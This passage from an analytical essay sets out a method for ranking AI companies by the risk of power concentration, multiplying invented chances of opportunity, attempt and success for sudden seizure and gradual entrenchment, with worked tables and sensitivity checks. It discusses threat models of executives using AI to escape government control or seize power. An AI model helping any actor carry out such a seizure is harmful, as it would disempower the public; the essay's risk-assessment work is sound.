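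The table doesn't rely on scrutiny working, because a regulator may be too slow or a chief executive may control the board. Public attention isn't enough either, because a company can be famous and unpopular but still impossible to remove.

Suppose Tarnfield, the invented cloud company that also sells AI, has a 20% chance of becoming very hard for governments to replace. If it does, there is a 25% chance that it tries to use this position to escape control, and a 40% chance that the attempt succeeds. Together, these give it a 2% chance of entrenchment (20% × 25% × 40%).

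Tarnfield then buys the company that makes most people's phones. Suppose this raises its chance of an opportunity from 20% to 30% and its chance of success from 40% to 50%. Its chance of entrenchment nearly doubles to 3.75%, although neither of those chances rose by more than half. Layers that seem moderately useful on their own can matter a great deal together.

But the purchase might also bring Tarnfield under much closer supervision. If new rules let governments switch suppliers easily, the chance of an opportunity might return to 20%. If inspectors made its leaders more cautious, the chance of an attempt might fall to 20%. The overall chance would then be 20% × 20% × 50%, or 2%, its starting value. A ranking therefore can't add the same fixed amount to every company's score for owning another layer.

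The first decision to make before any of these estimates is which businesses to count as a single actor. Businesses belong together if the same people can direct them, so Google DeepMind belongs with the rest of Alphabet. OpenAI and Microsoft should stay separate, even though Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, because Microsoft can't appoint OpenAI's directors. Microsoft's stake and contracts should still count as influences on each company's chances.

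Whoever compiles a ranking also has to decide how much of a layer the company holds. Rented data centres shouldn't count fully as a lab's own, and a chip design should count for less when only one factory can make the chip. A useful test is whether the company would still have the layer six months after falling out with its partners.

### A lab and an incumbent

The following example uses invented figures for two companies to show how the method works. One is a lab that is often first with the best models. The other is an incumbent that is usually somewhat behind but has its own data centres and billions of users. The chance that leaders would attempt to concentrate power is the same throughout, so that differences in character don't affect the comparison.

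| Company and route | Opportunity | Attempt | Success | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, sudden seizure | 25% | 20% | 40% | 2% |
| Lab, gradual entrenchment | 25% | 20% | 40% | 2% |
| Incumbent, sudden seizure | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| Incumbent, gradual entrenchment | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |

The lab is more likely to get a chance to seize power because it leads more often. The incumbent would be more likely to succeed if it tried, because no supplier could switch off its computers. The incumbent's greatest advantage is in entrenchment, since many people and organisations already rely on it.

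If entrenchment and a sudden seizure of power are equally bad, the incumbent is more dangerous, with a total risk of 6 compared with the lab's 4. If entrenchment has a severity of 1 and a seizure has a severity of S, the lab's risk is 2S + 2 and the incumbent's is S + 5. The lab therefore ranks higher only if a seizure is more than three times as bad as entrenchment.

| How bad a seizure is compared with entrenchment | Lab's risk | Incumbent's risk | Higher risk |
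|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 4 | 6 | Incumbent |
| Twice as bad | 6 | 7 | Incumbent |
| Three times as bad | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| Five times as bad | 12 | 10 | Lab |

A seizure of power might be worse than entrenchment because it might involve killing and could leave everyone at the mercy of one person, while an entrenched company might still want contented customers. Entrenchment also takes longer, so people have more chances to soften it. But a regime that took power by force might have many enemies and fall sooner, like the unpopular military government in Ghana that gave power back.

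The answer also depends on what counts as success, and the same definition should apply to both severity and probability. If both routes have to end in extreme concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it, with a majority of people severely disempowered and no way to reverse it, the outcomes are similarly bad. It would take a special reason, such as an unusually cruel dictator, to make one more than three times as bad as the other. If a company only has to be able to block laws it dislikes to count as entrenched, a seizure could easily be ten times as bad as entrenchment, but companies would also become entrenched more often. If this weaker definition doubled both companies' chances of entrenchment, to 4% for the lab and 10% for the incumbent, a seizure would have to be more than six times as bad as entrenchment for the lab to rank higher.

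Martin gave AlphaBrain's takeover a severity of 4 and AdvanTech's monopoly a 3, so he considered the takeover about a third worse. If we use that ratio as a rough guide, the incumbent's risk would be about 6.3 and the lab's about 4.7. This only weakly supports ranking the incumbent first, because the scores are based on intuition and AdvanTech gains less power than the incumbent would if it entrenched itself successfully.

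### How easily could the order change?

The break-even point is the incumbent's extra chance of entrenchment divided by the lab's extra chance of seizure. In the example, that is three percentage points divided by one, so a small change in the lab's extra chance of seizure can move the break-even point a lot.

| Change to the example | How many times as bad a seizure must be for the lab to rank higher |
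|---|---|
| None | More than 3 |
| Lab's chance of seizure is 4% | More than 1 |
| Incumbent's chance of seizure is 1.5% | More than 6 |
| Scrutiny halves the incumbent's chance of entrenchment, to 2.5% | More than 0.5 |
| Incumbent's chance of seizure is 2% | No ratio is high enough |

Nobody can currently tell a 1% chance of seizure from a 1.5% chance, so estimates for the two companies may not settle which should rank first. And if each of the three chances could be twice or half its estimate, their product could be eight times too high or too low. Goldstein and Sastry, in *The PPOu Framework*, a method for assessing malicious uses of AI, note that it is often unclear whether people misjudge how likely and how severe such threats are. A ranking would reflect this uncertainty better if it gave ranges and put companies whose ranges overlap in the same tier.

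Multiplying guesses may only make them look scientific, since the result is no better than the guesses. It can also mislead. If a plot is divided into ten steps and each is given an 80% chance, the overall chance comes out at about 11%, even if anyone able to complete the hardest step would almost certainly manage the rest. This is a reason to use few steps and to check the total against a direct guess. For example, forecasters who accept the AI Futures Project team's range of 2% to 20% for a chief executive becoming dictator shouldn't give ten companies a 5% chance each. At most one company could succeed, so those chances would add up to 50%.

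The method is mainly useful for showing where two people disagree. If one puts labs first because they lead the frontier, and the other puts incumbents first because nobody can shut off their data centres, the first is making a claim about opportunity and the second about success. They could look for evidence on each claim separately, whereas a single influence score would hide the disagreement.

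The two routes may also overlap. In Kastner's story, a chief executive secretly gains control of his company's AI and then lets the whole country come to depend on it. Counting this under both routes would count one disaster twice. An assessor should count it only under the route by which the executive first escaped outside control, which was the secret seizure.

The comparison changes most if the incumbent catches up with the frontier. If its chance of a sudden seizure rises to the lab's 2% while its chance of entrenchment stays at 5%, it is at least as dangerous as the lab on both routes, so the ranking no longer depends on how much worse a seizure would be than entrenchment. The lab could then rank as the greater risk only if scrutiny reduced the incumbent's chance of seizure or entrenchment below the lab's.
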